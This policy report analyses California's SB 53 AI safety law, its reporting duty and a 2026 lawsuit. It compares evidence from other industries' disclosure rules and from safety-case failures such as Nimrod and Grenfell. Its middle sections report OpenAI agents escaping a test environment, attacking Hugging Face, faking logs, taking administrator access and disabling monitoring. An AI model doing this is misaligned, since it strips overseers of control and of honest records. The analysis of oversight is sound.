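| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | No injury, but the deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk" | Disputed | Probably, because the draft had no condition about catastrophic risk |

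Only deception could have made the attack reportable. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined each reporting condition and concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report.

In July, it was unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI. They had certainly bypassed its restrictions, but they might just have been using every available means to solve the task, and nothing public showed whether they had tried to hide it. METR later found faked logs, which make it much easier to argue that the agents were deceptive.

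The reporting duty excludes only evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking on set tasks, so Arnold and Llerena think the attack arguably falls outside the exclusion. Press summaries have overstated the exclusion. KQED writes that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, and Mission Local describes the reporting duty as covering incidents outside an evaluation. Under this broader reading, a developer could avoid many reports by describing its work with unreleased models as evaluation.

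Arnold and Llerena think the condition about catastrophic risk is the hardest to satisfy. Nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited, so the attack fell far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. It did show that the models could hack without human direction, but most improvements in AI capabilities increase the possible consequences of a model's actions.

There is a decent argument that the reporting duty did cover the attack. The statute's list of ways to cause a catastrophe includes a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control, and these models did both. The statute also requires only a demonstration of increased risk, which needn't involve any mass harm. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). But the statute doesn't specify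 a baseline for the increase in risk. If OpenAI already knew that its models were dangerously good at hacking, it could argue that the attack only confirmed a known risk.

At an Assembly hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold". Mission Local also quotes a spokesperson for the office as saying that SB 53 isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable. Snow's conclusion is defensible because of the condition about catastrophic risk, but he spoke before METR published its findings about the logs, and the question is less clear-cut than he suggested. His office only receives the reports, and a court would have the final say on what the definition means.

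### Why a narrow trigger produces little information

Legislators wrote in SB 53's findings that timely reports would help the government respond when dangerous capabilities emerge in these models. If developers must report only after deaths or injuries, the reports can't serve this purpose very well, and the government would usually hear about a mass-casualty disaster without them.

The provision on deception is supposed to catch earlier warnings. But to know whether it has to report, a developer must work out whether its model deceived it and how much the incident shows about the risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena object that incident reports exist to produce this kind of information, so the law shouldn't require developers to have it before they report.

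The 15-day period also starts only when the developer discovers the critical safety incident. A developer that never checks its logs for tampering may never discover any deception and so never have to report it. In this case, the evidence about the logs became public about five weeks after OpenAI's first announcement, and only because OpenAI had let outsiders look.

Many other incidents may have stayed below the threshold. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI counted these cases itself, and they were not necessarily all cyberattacks. Unless somebody was injured, OpenAI didn't have to report any of them as a loss of control.

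One of OpenAI's later disclosures fits the provision on deception better than the Hugging Face attack does. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the company reported in early October that internally deployed agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. That sounds like subverting a developer's monitoring outside an evaluation, although it would also have to meet the provision's condition about catastrophic risk. Outsiders can't easily find out whether OpenAI filed a report, because SB 53 exempts these reports from public records requests.

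### Why legislators feared a broad trigger

Under the July 2025 draft, a developer would have had to report any loss of control that damaged property, and the committee's proposed amendments defined property to include intangible property. If a coding agent had ignored its instructions and deleted a customer's files, that could have been a critical safety incident. With millions of people using agents, a developer might have had to file thousands of such reports, and the state would have had to review each one.

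Companies also worried about the deadline. The trade associations, whose objections helped narrow the bill, argued in their letter to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that a developer may not know all the facts within 15 days.

A badly designed reporting duty could even make developers less careful. Arnold and Llerena warn that if developers have to report what their risk assessments find, but the law sets no minimum for those assessments, developers have a reason to do fewer of them or make them less rigorous.

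These are good reasons to make reporting easy and forgiving, but they don't justify waiting until somebody is hurt. Arnold and Llerena would require brief reports about a wide range of incidents and apply the narrow definition only to more burdensome disclosures. A developer could send a simple notice while it was still dealing with an incident and give the details later. It could combine less urgent incidents in a periodic report. An agency with the power to write rules could then drop categories that were no longer informative, which would eliminate most reports about deleted files.

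SB 53 already has some of these features. An initial report needs only the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. The developer can amend it later. But a developer that isn't sure whether an incident qualifies still has to explain why it does, and its lawyers may object to that. The law could avoid this problem by letting developers report an incident as a precaution, without conceding that they had to.

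### What OpenAI disclosed and what it left out

The public probably learned more from OpenAI's voluntary announcement than it would have from a mandatory report. A report under SB 53 would have gone confidentially to the emergency office, which will publish only anonymised, aggregated information once a year from 2027.

But OpenAI chose what to include. Arnold and Llerena list questions that its first account left open, such as how hard it was to escape the test environment, what instructions and incentives the models had received, and how long OpenAI took to notice. They also ask whether earlier incidents should have alerted the company.

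OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, according to Mission Local, but it limited METR and Redwood Research's investigation to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how serious its security failures were, or how effectively it had investigated and fixed them. They could therefore explain much more about the agents than about the company. The Attorney General alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escaped agents in the weeks before the attack, and learned what had happened only when Hugging Face told it.

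OpenAI wasn't unusually secretive, though. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes only after OpenAI had announced its own. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* adds that AI companies have often disclosed such incidents weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. On 16 September OpenAI published a new incident disclosure policy, promising to lean towards transparency even when unsure how much an incident mattered. That is a much broader trigger for disclosure than SB 53's, but OpenAI adopted it voluntarily and can presumably change it.

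Another drawback of relying on voluntary disclosure is that the companies that disclose most attract the most criticism. A legal duty would at least apply to competitors that disclose less as well.

### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for serious incidents and strengthen their cybersecurity throughout development. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI had strongly opposed SB 1047 and didn't support SB 53 until after Newsom signed it.

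OpenAI wanted to define serious incidents as conduct that could bypass another company's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This definition would cover the Hugging Face attack without requiring proof of deception or a risk of catastrophe, but it would leave out incidents that affect only the developer. The Attorney General alleges that OpenAI's agents also gained administrator access to the company's own critical systems. The definition wouldn't obviously cover an attack like that, which may be at least as worrying because the developer uses its internal systems to control its models.

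Some people suspected that OpenAI wanted to burden its rivals. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI control company AI Squared, who said that the extra costs could create a "moat" around established companies, though he also thought the protections might be necessary. A year earlier, OpenAI had warned Newsom that young companies often can't absorb the costs of complying with regulation.

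The suspicion is reasonable, but the smallest companies have little to fear from OpenAI's proposal unless legislators also lower SB 53's computing threshold. An earlier version of the bill, as given in the July 2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, described developers above that threshold as spending hundreds of millions of dollars on their models. The proposal would be a bigger problem for a mid-sized company that can barely afford to train such a model.

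The request came too late to have much chance that year. California's legislative session ended on 31 August, ten days after OpenAI's post, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. The changes don't seem to have passed. CBS News still described SB 53 as a 2025 law and mentioned no amendment when it reported in September that Newsom had signed the two laws on AI auditors.

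Newsom's spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 was designed to be updated as threats evolve. But the definition of a critical safety incident isn't one of those the state must review each year, so legislators would have to reconsider it on their own initiative.

### The state sues under older laws

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. The first page of the complaint cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisance, but not SB 53. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* likewise describes two claims, neither under SB 53.

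The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A plaintiff can prove an "unlawful" practice by showing a breach of another statute, so SB 53 could still play an indirect part in the case. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public by promising secure test environments and robust monitoring, and that it let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. In the nuisance claim, the state argues that OpenAI's unsafe testing threatened many people and that its potential harm outweighed its social value.

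SB 53 isn't one of the main claims, even though Bonta also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. Those policies may not have been part of OpenAI's legal framework, and its promises about secure testing may not count as statements about catastrophic risk. The emergency office had also said publicly that the attack wasn't reportable, which would make it awkward for the state to sue over a missing report.

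The older laws also offer different remedies. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant under the Unfair Competition Law, far below SB 53's maximum of $1 million. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI companies, the total would be $400,000. It could be far higher if the court counted every misleading statement or every customer who relied on one. More importantly, the state wants the court to order OpenAI to change how it develops and tests models and to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

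Bonta's office alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If that's true, the state has spent months trying to obtain facts that OpenAI might have had to report routinely under a broader duty.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the Attorney General's office. The lawsuit might make other companies less willing to volunteer information, although OpenAI would have struggled to keep this attack secret for long after Hugging Face announced it. The case is at an early stage, and no court has ruled on either claim.

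## What do measurements from other industries show?

SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, so nobody can yet measure whether it makes AI development safer. But governments and trade associations have relied on similar duties for decades, and researchers have measured some of the results. Laws that only required disclosure produced many documents, but the evidence that they improved conduct is patchy. Companies that had to write plans did somewhat better, at least for a few years. The most worrying results come from banks, which underestimated their own risks when a higher estimate would have cost them money.

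### Laws that only require disclosure

Section 54 of Britain's Modern Slavery Act 2015 explicitly permits an extreme form of minimal compliance. Each year, companies that do business in the UK and have an annual turnover of at least £36 million must publish a statement either describing the steps they took to keep slavery out of their business and supply chains or disclosing that they took none. The government can ask a court to order a company to publish a missing statement, but the section sets no fine.

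Many companies haven't done even this much. In 2019 an independent review for the government estimated that about 40% of the companies covered were not complying at all. Three years later the Financial Reporting Council, a British regulator, worked with Lancaster University to examine 100 listed companies. About one in ten had no statement, and only a third of the published statements were clear and easy to read. These audits had no comparison group, so they can't show whether companies would have done less without the Act. They also can't show whether anyone escaped slavery, because they assessed only documents.

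The California Transparency in Supply Chains Act, in force since 2012, also lets companies comply while doing little. Large retailers and manufacturers must disclose to what extent, "if any", they audit their suppliers and take four other measures. Birkey and colleagues (2018) read the disclosures of 105 retailers and judged them more symbolic than substantive. But Guoman She (2022) compared companies covered by the act with companies outside it, and found that the covered companies began to check their suppliers more and that the suppliers' human rights records improved. This second study has the stronger design because it has a comparison group. Its main weakness is that abuse in a distant factory is hard to observe, so any measure of it depends partly on what becomes public.

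Researchers know more about American reports on "conflict minerals". Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, companies listed in the United States must investigate whether the tin, tungsten, tantalum and gold in their products may have financed armed groups in or around the Democratic Republic of Congo, and report the results to the Securities and Exchange Commission each year. They may continue to buy from anyone.

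*Challenges for Global Supply Chain Sustainability* (Kim and Davis, 2016) analysed all the conflict minerals reports from the first two years, about 1,300 a year. Almost 80% of the companies couldn't determine where their minerals came from, and 1% could confidently certify their products as conflict-free (The Journalist's Resource, *Conflict minerals and firms' ignorance over their supply chains*). GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, found that 94% of companies filing in the first year said they had exercised due diligence, but none could tell whether their minerals had benefited armed groups.

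Companies may have failed to find out because they couldn't or because they hardly tried. Kim and Davis favour the first explanation. Companies with more suppliers found it harder to vouch for their products, and spending more on the investigation didn't significantly improve their chances of doing so. But *Shining Light on Global Supply Chains* (Sarfaty, 2015) found that only about 7% of companies reported strong due diligence in 2014. The campaign groups Amnesty International and Global Witness checked 100 reports for Amnesty's *Digging for Transparency* and judged nearly 80% of the companies' efforts inadequate. Each explanation is probably right for some companies, but we can't tell how many from the reports alone.

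In 2022, 53% of the companies that performed due diligence still couldn't determine the origin of their minerals, according to GAO. Supporters of such laws hope that customers and investors will punish companies for such answers, but Maciá (2023) noted that hardly anyone had tested whether they do. The reviews of the reports have the same weakness as the British audits. They compare companies covered by the law with each other, not with companies outside it.

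An AI developer has less excuse for not knowing than a phone maker does, because it can test its own model whenever it likes, while the phone maker may be several companies removed from the mine. But the conflict-minerals law made companies admit that they didn't know, while SB 53 lets developers stay vague.

### Laws that require a plan

The pollution-prevention planning laws that 14 American states adopted resemble SB 53's framework duty more closely. In Massachusetts, for example, a factory that uses large amounts of toxic chemicals must study where it uses them, look for ways to use less, and have a certified planner approve the resulting plan. The factory doesn't have to carry out the plan, so in this respect the law requires less than SB 53, which makes developers comply with their own frameworks.

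These plans seem to have worked anyway. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) compared plants subject to planning laws with plants elsewhere, using a sample of just over 31,000. Plants that had to plan reduced toxic releases by more. They were also more likely to cut pollution at its source, which might mean switching to a less harmful solvent instead of filtering the fumes.

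The likely reason is that factories pay for toxic waste twice, first to buy the chemical and again to dispose of what they don't use. They may not have noticed how much they could save until a law made them check. This would also explain why the benefit seems to have faded about six years after a state adopted its law. Once a plant has made the cheap improvements, writing another plan doesn't help it pay for the expensive ones.

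The comparison has two main weaknesses. First, states that pass planning laws may differ from other states in ways that also reduce pollution, such as having stricter inspectors. Second, the plants report their own releases, so some of the improvement might come from changes in reporting rather than from less pollution. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, another study of state prevention programmes, found that reported releases could rise or fall depending on whether regulators could verify them.

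The food industry has a measure that doesn't depend on what firms report. The American meat and poultry rules of 1996 required each plant to write and follow its own hazard plan, and government staff tested carcasses for salmonella. Salmonella contamination of chicken carcasses fell by 56% between 1995 and 2000, while plants were introducing their plans, but by only another 13% over the next seven years. Williams and Ebel (2012) combined these figures with records of human illness and estimated that chicken caused about 190,000 fewer salmonella illnesses in 2000 than in 1995, with a plausible range of 37,000 to 560,000.

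But the rules covered the whole industry, so there were no plants without plans for comparison. The rules also limited how many carcasses could test positive, so the improvement can't be credited to the plans alone. The chicken results support a law that combines self-written plans with an independent test of the product. The state AI laws require the plans but include no such test.

### Promises without penalties

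In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and ruined the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The American chemical manufacturers' association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to join. *Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash, 2006) explains that the programme makes managers assess the risk of accidents, write an emergency plan and train their staff, but doesn't require any particular technology or level of performance.

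The codes of conduct contained over 100 practices but left much unspecified. One code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could meet it by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result, which no outsider had to verify. A member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a company for falling short.

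King and Lenox measured pollution at 3,606 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each plant's pollution with the amount expected for its size and line of business. Companies that joined Responsible Care were dirtier than average to begin with, and after joining they improved more slowly than non-members.

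The slower improvement might reflect what kind of companies joined. When King and Lenox compared companies with themselves over time, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. This second test is weak because it relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period. So there is no evidence that the programme reduced pollution, and only shaky evidence that it slowed progress. (Total toxic emissions from the industry fell by nearly half over the decade, which the association could easily have presented as a success for its programme.)

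A later study, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, dealt better with the question of who joins by using the fact that a company joins as a whole. If Dow Chemical faces pressure over a plant in New Jersey, it may be more likely to join, and then its plant in Louisiana joins too. Pressure in New Jersey shouldn't directly change how much the Louisiana plant pollutes, so any change there is more likely to come from the programme. An early version of the study found no average reduction, and some calculations showed increases of 7–9%. The final version, based on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, estimated that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. The method fails if a company that cleans up one plant learns how to clean up its others, though the researchers tested for this.

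The same two researchers found the opposite for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), they estimated that membership prevented about three serious accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. When they instead matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, they estimated that membership prevented only 0.66 accidents a year for every 100 plants.

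These estimates are fragile. Members' plants had more accidents than other plants, and the benefit appears only after a statistical adjustment for the kind of company that joins. The data contained 304 accidents, and the main result is significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than usual. The effect on fatal accidents was not significant. Li, Khanna and Vidovic later studied 1,136 plants in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* and found that accidents didn't fall significantly further after the association made outside certification mandatory in 2005.

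*Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, a presentation by Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, offers a good explanation for the difference between accidents and pollution, if the difference is real. Preventing accidents was already in companies' interest, and Responsible Care helped them do it. An explosion injures a company's own workers, damages its plant and raises its insurance costs, and managers can often make one less likely by paying closer attention. Cutting toxic emissions may require new equipment, and many of the chemicals were unregulated, so companies gained little by emitting less.

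AI developers might respond to flexible laws in the same way. A developer has strong commercial reasons to stop thieves from copying its model, so even a vague duty could prompt useful work on security. It has weaker reasons to spend months checking whether the model would help someone build a weapon, because most of the harm would fall on other people.

Short and Toffel (2010) studied when companies keep a promise to police themselves, using a sample of industrial plants subject to the US Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that look for their own violations, report them and fix them. Plants were more likely to keep this promise if inspectors often visited them and their competitors, and less likely if they had made it under an explicit threat of punishment or had a poor compliance record. The plants chose whether to make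 the promise, so some of these differences may come from their managers' attitudes and not from the inspections.

These promises were most reliable under routine inspections, which SB 53 doesn't provide for. The finding about threats is harder to apply to AI. It suggests that threatening one company into a commitment works less well than monitoring the whole industry, but it doesn't mean penalties are useless.

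### When banks measured their own risk

Banks resemble AI developers in one important way, since some of them design the tests that determine how strictly the rules treat them.

A bank has to fund part of each loan with its shareholders' money, called capital, so that it can absorb losses when borrowers don't repay. Capital is expensive, so banks like to use less of it. Under the older rules, an unsecured loan of €100 to a company generally required €8 of capital, however risky the company was. New international rules, which Germany introduced in 2007, let banks estimate each borrower's chance of defaulting within a year. A formula turned the estimate into a capital requirement, and a lower estimate meant less capital.

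Supervision of these models was fairly strict. A bank had to use a model internally for at least three years and get the supervisor's approval before using the model to set its capital requirements. It also had to check the model every year and adjust it if the estimates didn't match actual defaults. But many banks had more than 100 models, with thousands of parameters in total.

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) covers 1,603 German banks from 2008 to 2012. The 45 banks that adopted the new method made about half the loans. They moved their loans to it in stages, so for several years each bank had some loans whose capital requirement depended on its own risk estimates and others whose requirement was fixed. The bank had to estimate the risk of both kinds.

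Two of these banks could lend to the same company when only one bank's estimate of its default risk affected how much capital that bank needed. Both banks were estimating the same thing, because a German company that defaults on one loan normally defaults on all of them. Yet for the same borrower in the same year, estimates were 22–29% lower where they affected capital. For a typical borrower, this reduced the required capital from about €6 to €5.20 per €100 lent.

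The researchers then compared the estimates with actual defaults. Estimates that didn't affect capital requirements were about right in 2008 and slightly too pessimistic afterwards, while those that did were too low in every year. The errors were largest for the borrowers that banks rated safest, as the table shows. The capital formula was steepest for those borrowers, so a small reduction in their estimated risk lowered required capital the most.

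| Chance of default reported by the bank | Actual defaults compared with the estimate | Capital required per €100 of unsecured lending | Capital required if the bank had used actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | About 9 times as high | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 times as high | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 times as high | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 times as high | €13.50 | €14.30 |

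Altogether, the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital, 76% more than the rules required of them on these loans.

Banks charged higher interest on the loans whose risk they were understating. This suggests that someone in the bank knew the loans were riskier than reported, and that the understatement wasn't simply a mistake, even though mistakes are more likely during a financial crisis. Banks that were short of capital also reported lower risks than better-funded banks did for the same borrower. The gap between capital and losses was wider under a version of the rules that let banks make more of the estimates themselves.

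The problem arose mainly in new loans. Banks didn't lower their estimates for existing loans when those loans moved to the new system. The models depend partly on judgements, such as how well a borrower is managed, and loan officers may have stopped recording unfavourable ones once these cost the bank money. They could have done so without altering a model or lying, and Behn and colleagues don't allege fraud.

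The study infers the banks' motives from patterns in the data, and its interest-rate figures cover only a small part of the loans. Banks also moved their best-tested models to the new system first, so the two groups of loans weren't identical. The estimates that mattered should therefore have been more accurate, but they were less accurate. This is the most convincing of these studies because it compares banks' judgements of the same borrower and checks them against what happened.

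An AI developer faces a similar temptation if a high score on a biology test would delay a release under its framework. Its staff choose how thoroughly to elicit the model's capabilities and which ambiguous answers to count. Each choice could be defensible and still push the score down. Karnofsky described much the same pressure when he explained why Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause.

A developer whose safety framework commits it to little has less reason to underestimate risk, because a bad test result doesn't oblige it to act. Requiring developers to act on their test results would remove that weakness but give them more reason to underestimate risk, unless outsiders ran the tests or could repeat them. The German case also shows that a regulator's power to approve a company's methods may not be enough to prevent underestimates.

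### How rare disasters limit the comparison

| Duty | What companies had to do | What others checked | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Modern Slavery Act | Publish a yearly statement, even if only to say they took no steps | Little, though a court can order publication | Many published nothing; the effect on slavery is unknown |
| California supply-chain act | Disclose whether and how they check suppliers | Little, though the Attorney General can go to court | Many symbolic statements, but some evidence of more checking |
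| US conflict-minerals law | Investigate and report the origin of four minerals | Campaigners and researchers read the reports | Most companies couldn't trace their minerals |
| State pollution-planning laws | Write a plan to use or release fewer toxic chemicals | Varied by state; plants reported their own releases | Reported releases fell faster, apparently for about six years |
| US meat and poultry rules | Write and follow a hazard plan, and meet a salmonella limit | Government staff inspected plants and tested carcasses | Contamination of chicken fell by 56% in five years |
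| Responsible Care, before outside certification | Follow general codes and assess themselves | Nobody outside had to verify anything | No fall in pollution because of the programme, but probably fewer accidents |
| US policy on self-policing | Find, report and fix their own violations | Environmental inspectors visited plants | Frequently inspected plants kept their commitments more often |
| German bank capital rules | Estimate default risk with their own models | Supervisors approved each model | Estimates fell below actual defaults where they affected capital |

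Researchers could measure pollution, contaminated chickens and loan defaults because these are common. The state AI laws aim to prevent disasters that may never happen even if developers are careless. According to the National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*, changes in the risk of such rare events seldom show up in incident data.

Suppose a law halves the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe from 2% to 1%. That would be a major improvement, but the chance of seeing no catastrophe over ten years would rise only from 82% to 90%. The most likely outcome would be no catastrophe with or without the law. The accident study had 304 events over 14 years, and its result was still uncertain.

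The comparison is therefore more useful for predicting developers' behavior than gains in public safety. Companies have incentives to write vaguely or measure themselves generously even when disasters are rare. Those incentives may be stronger in that case, because a bank that underestimates its risks sees more defaults than expected within a year, while an AI developer could underestimate its risks for decades before anything exposed the error.

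Regulators could partly make up for this by counting near misses, such as models that escape a test environment or disable their monitoring. The German researchers could expose the banks' errors because the central bank's register of large loans included both the banks' estimates and the defaults. California has no comparable record for AI because SB 53 doesn't require developers to report most near misses.

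## How did disasters happen at organisations whose safety paperwork was accepted?

Catastrophes are too rare to study statistically, so much of what we know about failures of safety paperwork comes from official inquiries into single disasters. Investigators can establish who wrote each document, who approved it and what they all overlooked, as they did for a military aircraft, an oil refinery, a tower block and an airliner. In each case, the organisations had produced most of the documents the rules required, and few people with the power to object had objected.

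### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably overflowed during mid-air refuelling and touched a duct carrying very hot air. The manufacturer had fitted the duct in about 1969, and two later modifications made a fire more likely.

Since September 2002, regulations had required military aircraft to have a safety case, the same kind of structured argument that OpenAI recently adopted for its models. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)* requires the argument to show that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment".

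A safety case starts with a large claim and breaks it into smaller ones until evidence can support or refute each of them. For the Nimrod, the large claim would be that the aircraft was acceptably safe to fly. A smaller claim might be that leaking fuel could not reach the hot duct, and maintenance records would be part of the evidence. Those records would have cast doubt on the claim, because Nimrods had a history of fuel leaks going back to the 1970s. The people writing the safety case would then have had to separate the fuel from the heat, add fire suppression or stop using the duct in flight.

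British nuclear inspectors expect a safety case to argue explicitly that the risks are as low as reasonably practicable, meaning that the operator has taken every precaution except those whose cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. According to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), a safety case should also identify the operating limits and maintenance on which the argument depends. SB 53 requires far less of a framework.

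The Nimrod's safety case took nearly four years and cost over £400,000, according to the official review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The defence company BAE Systems did the first two phases, and a Ministry of Defence project team did the third. QinetiQ, another defence company, was the independent adviser.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the review, called the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". His executive summary, reproduced as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, explains how it was accepted. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", including the risk of fire around the duct. At handover meetings in 2004, its staff gave the impression that they had finished and deliberately did not disclose how much work remained. The ministry's team had put a fairly junior person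 in charge and didn't read the reports carefully. QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of them. The ministry's team then rated the fire hazard as "Tolerable".

Nobody working on the Nimrod safety case intended the aircraft to burn. Most of them assumed it was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as a form to fill in. In November 2004, while they were still working on it, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought the rupture should have alerted them to the danger.

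Haddon-Cave (2017) added in a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, that the people who flew and maintained the aircraft had played no part in writing its safety case, and very few knew it existed. The safety case didn't address the lack of a fire suppression system in the part of the aircraft where the fire started. He listed a dozen faults common to military safety cases. The people writing them tended to set out to argue that the equipment was safe, which is a poor way to look for reasons it might not be. They gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Auditors checked whether people had followed the process, but seldom whether the argument was any good.

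Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, had heard much the same about railway safety cases after the Ladbroke Grove train crash of 1999. A former railway inspector told him that auditors followed paper trails without checking what was happening in practice.

Haddon-Cave still wanted to keep safety cases, which he called invaluable when people use them properly. He recommended renaming them "risk cases", making them much shorter, and having the armed forces write them with help from front-line staff. These are sensible changes, but insiders writing a short document can also be complacent, and those at the ministry had been as sure as anyone that the Nimrod was safe.

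### Richmond, where nobody had to prove that safeguards worked

On 6 August 2012 a corroded pipe ruptured at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California. A cloud of vapour engulfed 19 employees and then caught fire, but all of them escaped without serious injury. About 15,000 people in the surrounding area sought medical treatment over the following weeks, according to the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB, 2022). The board is a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents and makes recommendations but can't issue rules.

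California's process-safety rules, like the federal ones, required refineries to analyse their hazards, keep equipment in working order and investigate incidents. Chevron had analysed the hazards of the unit where the pipe failed. It didn't have to submit the analysis for approval, so no official had accepted it the way the ministry accepted the Nimrod's safety case. Inspectors could ask to see such documents but rarely examined a refinery in depth.

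The board's investigators described these rules as "activity-based rather than goal-based" in a presentation to a public meeting (CSB, 2014). Suppose a refinery's staff write down that a pipe might corrode and leak, and list regular inspections as the safeguard. They have carried out the activity, but they may never have asked whether the inspections cover the thinnest part of the pipe or how fast the metal is wearing away. The investigators found that Chevron had not rigorously evaluated how effective its safeguards were, reviewed how the equipment could deteriorate, or acted on recommendations from its own staff.

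In a draft report of December 2013, the board's staff called on California to adopt a safety case system, under which Chevron would have had to persuade a regulator that its precautions were good enough. The announcement, CSB's *In Wake of Chevron 2012 Pipe Rupture and Fire in Bay Area* (2013), cited Britain, Norway and Australia as successful examples. But in January 2014 two of the board's three members declined to adopt the draft and wanted more study of whether the system would work in California. The final version concentrated on particular features of such a system, including an analysis of whether safeguards are effective and more thorough inspections by technically qualified staff (*CSB wants big changes in Calif. refinery regulations*, in the trade magazine ISHN).

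Richmond is the best example here of a specification gap, although existing rules did give the state grounds for action, which it used only after the fire. California's workplace safety agency then proposed fines of nearly $1 million, partly because Chevron had not followed its own experts' advice to replace the pipe, and Chevron pleaded no contest to six criminal charges.

In 2017 California introduced refinery rules that require companies to assess how well their safeguards work and review how their equipment might deteriorate. Chevron's own engineers had understood this type of corrosion long before the fire. The equivalent technical knowledge about AI doesn't always exist, but legislators and regulators can still ask whether a safeguard works before the science of testing is settled.

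### Grenfell Tower and the guidance that replaced the law

On 14 June 2017 a kitchen fire in Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, spread to the cladding that contractors had recently added to the outside. Seventy-two people died. English building regulations required external walls to "adequately resist the spread of fire", taking into account the building's height, use and position. This was an open standard of the kind Kaplow described, because somebody had to decide later what "adequately" meant.

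Most people in the industry worked from Approved Document B, the government's guidance on how to comply, rather than from those words. For walls more than 18 metres above the ground, it called for surfaces rated "Class 0" or a European equivalent. The Class 0 rating was based on small-scale laboratory tests that mostly measured how a product's surface behaved. The panels at Grenfell had two thin sheets of aluminium around a polyethylene core, which burns fiercely once a fire reaches it. A panel like this could do well in a small-scale test and still be very dangerous on a tall building.

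Officials had reason to know this. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* (2024) found that similar panels had burned violently in a large test for the government in 2001. The government kept the results confidential and did not tighten the guidance.

Manufacturers also misled the people who relied on the tests. Arconic, which made the panels, had found in 2004 that they performed very badly when folded into the shape later used at Grenfell. It did not give that result to the body that certified them. Celotex, which made most of the insulation, passed a full-scale wall test in 2014 after adding fire-resistant boards at critical points, and its marketing left the boards out. The inquiry concluded that there had been "systematic dishonesty" among the makers of the panels and insulation. (Arconic's French subsidiary has denied selling an unsafe product or misleading anyone.)

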